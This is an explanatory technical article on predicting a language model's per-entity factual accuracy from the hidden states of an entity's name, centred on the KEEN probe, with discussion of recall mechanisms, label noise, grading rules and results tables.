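# Predicting how much a language model knows about an entity from its hidden states, before it answers

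## What is being predicted, and why a name's representation might reveal it

Large language models answer factual questions using information stored in their parameters during training, and they are far more accurate about some subjects than others. A model may get almost everything about Napoleon right and almost everything about a provincial politician wrong, in equally fluent prose. Researchers have tried to predict this accuracy from a name alone, before the model writes anything. They give the model the name of an entity (a person, place, work or organisation), record the numbers it computes while processing the name, and use those numbers to estimate how accurately it will answer questions about the entity.

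Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, define the task as follows. Take an entity s, say Napoleon, and a fixed set of n common questions about it with known answers: where he was born, who his father was, what religion he had. The quantity to predict is the per-entity accuracy,

y(s) = (1/n) · Σ 1[model's answer to question i = correct answer to question i],

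where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Six right answers out of ten give 0.6. The knowledge estimate is a prediction of y(s) by a method that sees the name and nothing else, neither the questions nor the answers. It is therefore a coarse number. As Gottesman and Geva point out, an estimate of 55% for Napoleon would not show that the model fails on the particular question of which military academy he attended.

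The usual ways of checking a model's knowledge require an answer first. A grader compares the answer with a reference or looks for documents that support it. Other methods put the same question to the model several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning sign, or ask the model how sure it is. Some detectors use the model's hidden states instead, though mostly for one whole question at a time. All of these checks have to be repeated for each new question. If it works, an estimate made from an entity's name would take one short computation and apply to any question about that entity.

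### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, for instance, splits "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon". Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B), and this vector passes through a stack of layers. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer updates it by addition:

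h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention component and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Only attention moves information between tokens, since the MLP transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token. Researchers often apply the same conversion to a hidden state from the middle of the network to see which words score highest there, although the results are rough, especially in early layers.

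In these models, attention at each token covers only that token and the ones before it. The hidden states at "N" and "ap" can't reflect the rest of the name, so "oleon" is the first position where the model has the whole name available, and researchers use the hidden state there. Text before the name can change that hidden state, but a question after it cannot.

### Probes, correlation and AUROC

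A probe is a small model that predicts some property from a language model's hidden states while the language model stays unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. To predict a share between 0 and 1, Gottesman and Geva pass the sum x through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Suppose a hidden state had three numbers, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), and the learned weights were (1, 2, −1). The sum is 0.2 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the sigmoid turns it into 0.82, so the probe predicts that the model will answer 82% of the questions correctly. A linear probe can do very little computation, so when it predicts well, the information was probably already in the hidden state in an accessible form.

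The model may not use that information, even if it can be read from the hidden states. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a Qwen model, information about which country a question asks for was readable in earlier layers than those where changing it affected the knowledge the model formed later. This matters less for estimating knowledge than for explaining how the model works, because the information can be a useful predictor even if the model doesn't use it.

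The studies score their predictions with three measures, and four imaginary entities are enough to show how they differ.

| Entity | Knowledge estimate | Per-entity accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Here it is 0.90. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks in place of values. C has a higher estimate than B but a lower accuracy, and this one swap lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.80. AUROC requires a yes-or-no label, so here an entity counts as well known if its accuracy is at least 0.5, which makes B and D the positive cases. AUROC is then the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case has the higher estimate. B's estimate is higher than A's but lower than C's, and D's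 is higher than both, so the AUROC is 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5.

Adding 0.2 to every estimate in the table would not change any of the three measures, even though the estimates would then be well above the accuracies. A good correlation means the probe can rank entities, but not that an estimate of 0.7 corresponds to 70% accuracy. Squaring a Pearson correlation gives the share of the variation between entities that it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36%.

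### How a model recalls a fact

The main evidence that a name's hidden state may contain useful information comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly ("Apple"). They then disabled parts of the computation to see how this affected recall, which they describe in three steps.

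In the first step, the early layers enrich the hidden state at the last token of the name with attributes of the entity. To measure this, Geva and colleagues converted that hidden state into vocabulary scores, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated the share that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, excluding common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was about 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J for the vectors that enter the first layer, averaged over the tokens of the name. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%, so most of the enrichment seems to come from the MLPs.

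Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt. Preventing the last token from attending to the words outside the name lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Finally, in the middle and upper layers, the last token attends to the name and extracts the attribute that fits the relation. Blocking this attention lowered the probability by up to 60%. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of attention in at least one layer already had the eventual answer as its top token. In the name's hidden state, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average. So the state at "Music" holds a large mixture of things related to the company, and the later layers still have to select the answer from it.

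Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that this selection is often quite simple. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they estimated a matrix W and a vector b from eight examples and computed βWs + b, where s is the hidden state at the last token of the name and β is a scaling constant. Applied to Miles Davis, the formula should give a vector that decodes to "trumpet". In 48% of the 47 relations they tested in GPT-J, such a map reproduced the model's own answer for a majority of entities. For company CEOs, no linear method they tried got beyond 6%, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies when prompted. GPT-J therefore encodes some facts in a form that a linear map cannot read.

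Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the outline of this account but revises its details. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two active sites in every language model it tested: early layers at the entity's tokens, and middle-to-late layers at the last token. The role of the MLPs is less certain. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and found that early attention contributes more than in the older account in the Qwen family and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen. Their results were mixed, though. Cutting off the most influential MLP layer in a small Qwen model removed 84% of the measured effect, while cutting off the most influential attention layer removed only 8%, perhaps because information bypassed that layer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar division of labour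 in a model that fills in masked text. Attention in the first layer and the MLPs of the next eight layers together restored the fact almost fully, but neither did so alone. Where the attributes end up matters more for a probe than which component writes them, and these studies still find the early lookup at the name's tokens.

More importantly, the hidden state at a name also depends on the text before it. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models of roughly 8 billion parameters. The year changed the hidden state at "Ronaldo" so that it favoured the club he played for that year. Information about the year also reached the last token of the prompt without going through the name, and for most prompts the models used both routes. There is therefore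 no single hidden state for Ronaldo, and an estimate taken after a neutral phrase may miss information that a particular question will bring in.

Later work suggests that the linear maps are cruder than they first appeared. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) found that collections of these maps can be compressed with little loss, and concluded that they pick up broad properties shared by many relations. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) found that how well a linear map works depends on the model, the layer and even the wording of the question.

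### Why an estimate looks possible

When a model has learned many facts about an entity in training, its early layers can add more information to the name's hidden state than when it has learned almost none, so the hidden states in the two cases should differ. A linear probe might detect that difference without identifying any of the facts.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) come closest to direct support in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They placed names in the neutral prompt "{} is known for", which specifies no relation, and measured what the model was ready to produce about each entity. In OLMo 3 7B, this measure predicted which of 28 relations a linear map could decode, with a Spearman correlation of 0.74. For individual facts within a relation, the median correlation was only 0.24. This fits the idea of estimating how much a model knows about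 an entity overall, rather than whether it will answer a particular question correctly.

But these studies don't establish that a model's hidden states look different before it fails to recall a fact. Geva and colleagues tested only facts the model got right, as did Hernandez and colleagues, so their results describe successful recall. Rohweder and colleagues included wrong answers, but they measured agreement with the model's own output, whether or not it was true.

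A hidden state can also contain many wrong associations. Geva and colleagues list "Thailand" and "Bangkok" alongside "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" among the words ranked highest by GPT-2's state for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia. Rohweder and colleagues found worse cases. For Rolf Thommessen, whom their dataset lists as an actor, the top-ranked token was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because the model associated the name with a law firm called Thommessen. For the actor Barry Sobel, the model produced associations that belong to a rabbi, Henry Sobel. A probe that measured only how much a state contains would overestimate what the model knows about such people.

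### Familiarity, knowledge and a correct answer

Familiarity, knowledge and correctness are easy to confuse. Familiarity is how strongly the hidden states indicate that a name appeared in the model's training data. Knowledge is the set of facts the model has stored about the entity. Correctness is whether the model's answer to a particular question is right.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals of familiarity at the last token of a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many components, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2, some components responded almost only to names the model could answer questions about, and others almost only to names it could not. "Michael Jordan" activated the first kind and the misspelt "Michael Joordan" the second. When they artificially strengthened the "known" component during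 a question about an invented basketball player, the model made up an answer instead of declining as it had before. This raised the recognition signal without giving the model any facts about the player. The study's labels also do not measure degrees of knowledge. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the entities in between, which are the ones a graded estimate would need to be tested on.

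A model can store a fact and still answer questions about it incorrectly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently framed questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. A name's hidden state is computed before any such reasoning, so accuracy can vary considerably for the same hidden state, depending on how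 much the model is allowed to reason.

Gottesman and Geva found the same separation inside the network. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B (trained it further) on text about one entity at a time and looked at 85 other entities on which its average accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24. When they took the hidden states of the names from an intermediate layer and inserted them near the end of the network, skipping most of the later layers, accuracy returned to within about 0.01 of its old level. The facts were still in the hidden states, but the later layers had stopped turning them into answers. A misleading prompt can have a similar effect. When Hernandez and colleagues prompted GPT-J with a repeated falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, the model ranked the true answer first 2% of the time, while their linear map recovered it from the name's hidden state 54% of the time.

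A model can also answer correctly without having stored the fact. For example, if a person has an Italian-sounding name, guessing "Italy" as their country of birth is likely to be right. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that such guesses may have affected their labels. Per-entity accuracy counts correct guesses as knowledge unless the questions are chosen to prevent them.

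## Measuring how much the model knows about each entity

A probe needs training examples, so researchers first measure how much a model knows about many entities by asking it questions and grading its answers. The probe then learns to predict those grades, including any that are wrong.

### Accuracy on a set of questions

Gottesman and Geva took their entities from PopQA, a dataset of about 14,000 questions that *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced to study less popular subjects. The questions come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triplets of entity, relation and answer. A hand-written template for each relation turns a triplet into a question, so (Napoleon, place of birth, France) becomes "Where was Napoleon born?", with "France" as the answer.

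PopQA covers 16 relations. Gottesman and Geva extended it to 42 so they could ask more questions about each entity, and sampled 3,472 entities with an average of 5.3 questions each. (The totals they list for their training and test sets imply 5.5.) Pythia 12B answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so its accuracy for that entity was 0.67.

The questions differ between entities because Wikidata holds different facts about a film than about a footballer. Equal scores for a film and a footballer are therefore based on different questions. Genre is the most common relation, with questions about 1,979 entities, while only 12 entities have a question about their editor.

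Gottesman and Geva mark answers leniently. They write several variants of each question to allow for other names for the entity and for answers at different levels of detail. They count the model as right if its output for at least one variant contains any accepted name for the answer. Extra variants make success more likely; a model with an independent 30% chance of success on each variant would have a 66% chance with three. Famous entities probably have more recorded aliases, so this rule may favour them slightly. The published list of templates pairs "place of death" with a question about birth. This may be a misprint, but if not, it affects 343 entities.

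### How much noise five questions leave

Suppose a model would correctly answer half of all reasonable questions about an entity, and a researcher picks five of them at random. The measured accuracy then has a standard deviation (SD, roughly the typical distance from the average) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) = 0.22. More than a third of the time, the measured accuracy will be 0.2 or lower, or 0.8 or higher. Even with Washington's 12 questions, the SD is about 0.14.

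No probe can predict which questions the researcher happens to pick, so this noise limits the correlation that any probe can reach. Imagine a perfect probe that outputs each entity's true accuracy t, meaning the model's accuracy over all reasonable questions. If t has mean μ and standard deviation τ across entities, and the researcher asks n questions about each, the probe's correlation with measured accuracy is

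r_max = √( τ² / (τ² + [μ(1 − μ) − τ²] / n) ).

The term after the plus sign is the noise variance t(1 − t)/n, averaged over entities. With μ = 0.4, τ = 0.2 and n = 5, both terms in the denominator equal 0.04, so the highest possible correlation is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The table keeps μ at 0.4 and varies the spread τ.

| SD of true accuracy | SD of measured accuracy (5 questions) | Highest correlation (5 questions) | Highest correlation (12 questions) |
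|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

An imperfect probe's score falls by the same proportion as a perfect one's. If the ceiling is 0.71, a probe whose estimates correlate at 0.85 with true accuracy will score 0.60 (0.71 × 0.85).

These assumptions are close to the real data. Gottesman and Geva report average accuracies of 0.35 for Pythia 12B and 0.45 for Vicuna 13B. They don't report the spread, but their results imply an upper limit on it, because a predictor with correlation r can't have a mean squared error below (1 − r²) times the variance of its target. Applying this to their popularity baseline gives an SD of measured accuracy of at most about 0.27 for Pythia and 0.30 for Vicuna. The corresponding ceilings on correlation are roughly 0.7 and 0.8, so their probes' correlations of about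 0.6 should be compared with those figures, not with 1.

The ceiling is not strict, however, because the calculation treats questions as interchangeable, when some relations are much easier than others. A probe that detects that a name is a film's could exceed the ceiling by exploiting the kinds of questions films tend to get, without detecting anything more about what the model knows.

### Correct claims in a biography

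Gottesman and Geva's second target is the fraction of correct claims in a biography that the model writes freely. For a biography with m claims, this is (1/m) · Σ aᵢ, where aᵢ is 1 if claim i is correct and 0 if it is false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure, called FActScore, in the paper of the same name.

Min and colleagues prompted models with "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into short statements that each contained one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then compared each statement with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score is the share of all statements, including irrelevant ones, that were labelled supported. ChatGPT scored 58%.

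Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a second language model to judge whether each statement is true. Their best variant for InstructGPT and ChatGPT came within 1.4 and 0.4 percentage points of the human scores, but it was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI, a system that uses web search. These are differences between averages over many biographies, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. A probe needs a good label for each entity, but Min and colleagues warn that their estimator is less reliable on individual judgments.

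On this measure, Pythia 12B scored 0.74 for George Washington, based on 35 claims. One error was the claim that he attended the College of William and Mary. If the claims were independent, the score's standard deviation would be 0.07, about half that of the score from the 12 questions. But the claims come from one text, and Min and colleagues found that claims become less accurate towards the end of a text, perhaps partly because early errors lead to later ones.

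The bigger difference is that the model chooses which facts to mention. FActScore measures the share of the model's claims that are correct but ignores coverage, the share of known facts that the model mentions, so a short, cautious biography can score higher than a fuller one. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured both for three groups of entities, divided by popularity. For GPT-5.4, coverage rose from 0.34 in the least popular group to 0.47 in the most popular, while the share of correct claims fell from 0.69 to 0.62. For DeepSeek V3.2, both rose. A probe trained to predict GPT-5.4's share of correct claims would therefore learn a target that is slightly lower for more popular entities.

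FActScore also gives every claim equal weight, so a person's nationality counts as much as their greatest achievement. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps this rule. Because the method checks each claim separately, it can miss mix-ups between people with the same name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a misleading paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each statement on its own.

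### Coarser labels

Some studies sort entities into groups instead of scoring each one. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right, but they checked three attributes for basketball players and six for films. A player therefore needed 67% of the answers to be right, compared with 33% for a film. A film was also more likely to count as known through guessing. If a model had a 20% chance of guessing each attribute correctly, a film would count as known 34% of the time and a player 10% of the time. Leaving out entities with exactly one right answer also makes the known and unknown groups easier for a probe to separate.

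In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish language models on 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 fabricated names in each of four categories, such as athletes and cities. The names were labeled without asking the models anything, so the labels reflect how much exposure to a name a model probably had in training but can't show what it learned. Under a strict marking scheme, the smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 famous athletes and the largest for 19, yet all 42 are labeled "known" for both models.

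### How marking rules change the labels

Even with perfect marking, lucky guesses can make a model seem to know more about an entity than it does, and not only when a name suggests a nationality. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that models tend to give the most common answer when a relation has few possible ones, such as "red" for colours. Accuracy on relations such as country and sport was often high and depended little on the entity's popularity, which also suggests guessing. Country, country of origin, citizenship, colour and sport make up nearly a quarter of the entity-relation pairs in Gottesman and Geva's list. If a model knew nothing about an entity but had a 60% chance of guessing each of two answers correctly, and got the other three wrong, its expected accuracy would still be 0.24.

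String matching misgrades some correct answers and some incorrect ones. *When Not to Trust Language Models* counts an answer as right if any part of it exactly matches an accepted answer. If the question is where someone was born and the accepted answer is "Paris", the wrong reply "born in Lyon, he later moved to Paris" passes. A correct answer fails if its wording doesn't match any accepted answer.

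Scores based on word overlap can be much worse. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, with a language model judge. On 200 answers marked by people, agreement with the human marks was 0.14 for ROUGE-L and 0.72 for the judge. The sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on typical answers. Using the judge instead of ROUGE-L to label answers also lowered the AUROC of one hallucination detector, which tries to flag false answers, from 0.85 to 0.58 for a Mistral model.

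A language model used as a judge needs a clear criterion for marking answers wrong. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two. Under "reference faithfulness", an answer fails if it includes anything the reference answer does not support. Under "factual correctness", it fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a false specific claim. If the reference for Napoleon's birthplace is "Corsica", the answer "Corsica, in 1769" fails on reference faithfulness because the reference does not give a year, but it passes on factual correctness because the year is right.

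Valjakka and colleagues compared automatic labels with human judgments of factual correctness on 900 answers. On a shared subset of 300, two people agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic methods agreed with people much less, and the methods closest to the faithfulness test erred mostly by marking correct answers as false. Asking judges about factual correctness instead improved agreement in most cases. Models probably add more detail about entities they know well, so a faithfulness test could lower those entities' scores in particular.

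The strictness of the marking also greatly affects the results. Brzezinka collected five answers per athlete and had Claude Opus 4.8 mark them twice. The strict marking was based only on whether an answer was factually correct, with no allowance for answers cut off by the length limit. The lenient marking required the person's identity and sport to be right and allowed harmless omissions, but still rejected major invented achievements. With lenient marking, the number of famous athletes for whom the smallest model got all five answers right rose from 0 to 6. Requiring only three correct answers raised it to 19.

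Refusals need their own scoring rule, and studies disagree on it. *CHORD* (2026), which trains a hallucination detector, groups refusals with correct answers, while *The Illusion of Progress* treats them as hallucinations and FActScore leaves them out. If a model declined every request about an entity, its score for that entity would be 1 under the first rule, 0 under the second and missing under the third. In Min and colleagues' larger test, Vicuna 13B gave no biography for 23% of the 500 people, probably including many of those it knew least about. Refusals are also hard to detect by searching for set phrases. When Brzezinka tried this on 2,520 answers, the only match was a song title, and the search missed both real refusals.

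### Labels that create a signal of their own

Scores based on a model's answers can also understate the information in its hidden states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

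Most of this information was also available without a probe. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The "yes" score was always higher, but moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81%. An 8-billion-parameter model was right 94% of the time when it had to choose between the two words, but 85% when it could write freely, largely because 113 of its replies contained neither word. Low accuracy can reflect a bias towards one answer or a failure to follow the format, as well as missing knowledge.

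The opposite error is more dangerous for probing research. Hidden states can contain information about what an answer will look like, so if the marks depend on appearance, a probe can predict them without detecting correctness. Marking errors unrelated to the hidden states would only add noise.

Villuri and colleagues found this when they had models write the conclusions themselves. With labels based on shared keywords, probes reached an AUROC of 0.856 in transfer tests, which use kinds of problem absent from training. Ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, reached 0.870. When two language models re-marked the answers more carefully, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With the revised labels, the simple features beat the probes by 12 to 13 percentage points in a 4-billion-parameter model. Most of the bad answers were fragments or half-finished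 conclusions, which are easy to spot from the text alone. The transfer tests did not expose the false signal, presumably because the answers' appearance was related to the labels in the same way in the new problems.

A probe on an entity's name works before the model answers, but this doesn't remove the risk. In the transfer tests, four measures of a problem's difficulty, including its number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than any probe applied just before the models began to write.

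These experiments used logic problems, so they do not show that the labels for entities have the same fault. For names, the most likely shortcut is the type of entity. Whether a name belongs to a film or a footballer affects which questions Wikidata supplies, how easy they are to guess and perhaps how many aliases count as right. A probe could therefore predict part of per-entity accuracy from type alone. Comparing the probe with a predictor given only the entity's type and the relations in its question set would show how large that part is.

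## Training a probe on the entity's name

Gottesman and Geva's probe, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities), applies one list of weights to the hidden state of a name. Training it took between one minute and half an hour on a single graphics card. Most of the design choices concern which hidden state to use and how to prepare it.

### How to build the probe

The language model receives the words "This document describes" followed by the name, with nothing after it. Gottesman and Geva avoid starting with the name because the hidden state at the first position of a text is often unusual in ways that have little to do with the word there. Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. The added words move the name away from that position without suggesting any particular relation. Gottesman and Geva don't report trying other phrases. Since the text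 before a name changes its hidden state, anyone using the probe should put the name after the same phrase it was trained with.

KEEN uses only the hidden state of the name's last token, which may not contain the whole name. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model could write out a full name from that state. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, reproduced 64% of names exactly from the state alone, and 93% when it could also copy from the original text. Reproducing a name is different from recalling facts about the entity, so this isn't a direct objection to KEEN. But if some useful information stays at the earlier tokens of a name like "Mandelbrot", the probe can't use it.

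The hidden states come from three consecutive layers around three quarters of the way through the model:

ℓ = ¾L − 1, ¾L, ¾L + 1,

where L is the number of layers. In a 32-layer model such as Llama 2 7B, these are layers 23, 24 and 25. Earlier research had found that models often extract an entity's attributes at about this depth, and that the attributes are easier to separate there. Using three layers allows for some variation between entities in where this happens.

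Gottesman and Geva checked the choice of layers by training probes on other sets of layers and comparing how well the probes' estimates correlated with per-entity accuracy. They used the vocabulary version of KEEN here, explained below, which performs about as well as the basic version.

| Layers used | Pythia 12B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| One upper-middle layer | 0.60 | 0.64 |
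| Three around ¾ of the depth (KEEN) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Five upper-middle layers | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Last three | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The exact choice of layers hardly matters, provided they aren't too early. Testing layers 19 to 23 in Llama 2 7B gave the same result, even though only layer 23 is among the three that KEEN uses.

More surprisingly, estimates from the first three layers already account for 20–25% of the variation between entities, compared with 41% for KEEN's own layers. A model has had little opportunity to retrieve facts by then, so part of what the probe detects may be fairly superficial, such as the language a name comes from or whether it looks like the title of a film.

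Before averaging the three layers, Gottesman and Geva rescale every number in the hidden state to run from 0 to 1:

ĥ = (h − min) / (max − min),

where the minimum and maximum are taken over a set of entities, separately for each layer and each position in the vector. Suppose the seventh number in layer 24 ranges from −2 to 6 across the entities and is 4 for Napoleon. Its scaled value is 6/8 = 0.75. If the scaled values in layers 23 and 25 are 0.65 and 0.70, the average is 0.70, and this becomes the seventh number in Napoleon's feature vector z. Hidden states usually grow larger in deeper layers, so without rescaling the deepest of the three would probably dominate the average. Anyone applying the probe to a new name needs to keep the old minima and maxima.

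The knowledge estimate is then

f(z) = σ(θ · z),

where σ is the sigmoid function and θ contains one weight for each number in z, which means 4,096 weights for Llama 2 7B and 5,120 for Llama 2 13B. Gottesman and Geva also tried leaving out the sigmoid, but the predictions then tended to settle in a narrow range around 0.5.

Training adjusts θ to minimise the squared difference between f(z) and the measured accuracy y. It used the AdamW optimiser with a weight decay of 0.01 (a mild penalty on large weights) and batches of 32 entities. The learning rates tried ranged from 0.00001 to 0.005, and the best for the basic version was 0.00001 or 0.0001, depending on the model. Training ran for a fixed number of passes through the data, between 100 and 3,000 for the basic version. The final probe was the checkpoint whose estimates had the highest Pearson correlation with accuracy on the validation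 set. This rule favours probes that order the entities well, even if their estimates are too high or too low overall.

The training set had 2,223 entities, the validation set 555 and the final test set 694, with no entity in more than one set. This separation is essential because the probe has more weights than there are training entities, so it could come close to memorising their scores. The probe could still rely on entity type, because all three sets contain films and footballers.

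Once trained, the probe needs one pass through the language model for each new entity. Gottesman and Geva calculate that asking the questions instead would take 5.3 to 27 times as long, not counting the work of marking the answers. A person or another program must first pick out the entity, and some questions don't have one. Gottesman and Geva give the example "How does exercise influence mental health?"

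### Results on questions

The table gives the correlation, across the test entities, between the estimates and the model's accuracy on each entity. For comparison, Gottesman and Geva trained the same kind of probe on the output of the last MLP and on that of the last attention component. Other researchers had used these outputs to detect false answers. The two columns on the right are for the vocabulary versions.

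| Model | Released | Last MLP output | Last attention output | Hidden states | Full vocabulary | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 2019 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 6B | 2023 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 12B | 2023 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
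| Vicuna 13B | 2023 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

They also tested Vicuna 7B, but left it out of the main results because it answered poorly and behaved inconsistently. Wikipedia page views, their measure of popularity, never correlated above 0.32 with accuracy.

Correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 are fairly high, given that noise in the labels limits them to roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The root mean squared error was between 0.20 and 0.25, and the small number of questions could by itself produce an error of about 0.2. I would be wary of comparing the models, because the correlation also depends on how much accuracy varies between entities, which differs by model.

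The hidden-state probe beat the attention probe by 0.04 to 0.08 and the MLP probe by 0.09 to 0.14. Gottesman and Geva take this as further evidence that a model's knowledge is concentrated in the representation of the entity. But all three probes use the last token of the name, so the comparison can't show that this position is special. It does suggest that the complete hidden state, which sums the outputs of every layer so far, is more informative than the output of a single component in the final layer. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the gap, because hidden states from the last three layers did about as well as KEEN's.

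The ranking of the probes also depends on the measure. For Pythia 12B, the attention probe had a lower mean squared error than the hidden-state probe (0.051 against 0.056), despite its lower correlation.

### Results on biographies

Gottesman and Geva also trained probes for two models to predict FActScore, the share of correct claims in a biography that the model writes. To test whether the probes trained on questions transfer to biographies, they compared those probes' estimates with the biography scores, without further training. Only one person appeared in both the biography data and the training set of questions.

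| Probe input | Pythia 12B, trained on biographies | Pythia 12B, trained on questions | Vicuna 13B, trained on biographies | Vicuna 13B, trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last MLP output | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Last attention output | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Hidden states | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Full vocabulary | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 50 tokens | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

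When trained on biographies, KEEN reached correlations of 0.77 for Pythia and 0.66 for Vicuna, but the attention probe matched it for Pythia and came within 0.01 for Vicuna. The test was also small, since the published p-values imply about 50 people for Pythia and 40 for Vicuna. With samples of that size, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.63 to 0.86 and 0.44 to 0.81. These results support the claim that a name's hidden state predicts the accuracy of a biography, but they don't show that KEEN's features work better than the attention output.

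The transfer result is more interesting because it bears on the worry that the probe mainly detects what type of thing a name refers to. The biography data contains only people, so distinguishing people from films can't explain the correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, though finer distinctions, such as between politicians and athletes, still could. The sample size is also in doubt. The caption gives the sample as all 500 people, but a correlation of 0.60 over 500 people would have a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰. The published p-value for Pythia is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which fits a sample of around 60.

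The probe trained on questions mainly transfers to biographies in how it orders entities. For Pythia 12B, its typical error on biography scores was 0.27, compared with 0.12 for the probe trained on biographies. Predicting the actual share of correct claims would require at least a few scored biographies to correct the overall level of its predictions.

### Newer models

These models date from 2019 to 2023, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. There appears to be no published rerun of KEEN on newer models. Gottesman and Geva didn't test the method on other architectures, but they expect it to work on ones such as the recurrent model Mamba, because researchers have found that Mamba also recalls facts through the last token of a name.

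The closest evidence comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who repeated their Gemma experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and again found components that respond to known and unknown entities. Strengthening the main "unknown" component made the chat version of the model refuse more often, and removing that component's direction from the weights made the model refuse less. These results show that a newer model's hidden states still carry a signal of familiarity at the entity's name, but not that a probe could distinguish an entity the model answers questions about with 40% accuracy from one it answers with 70%.

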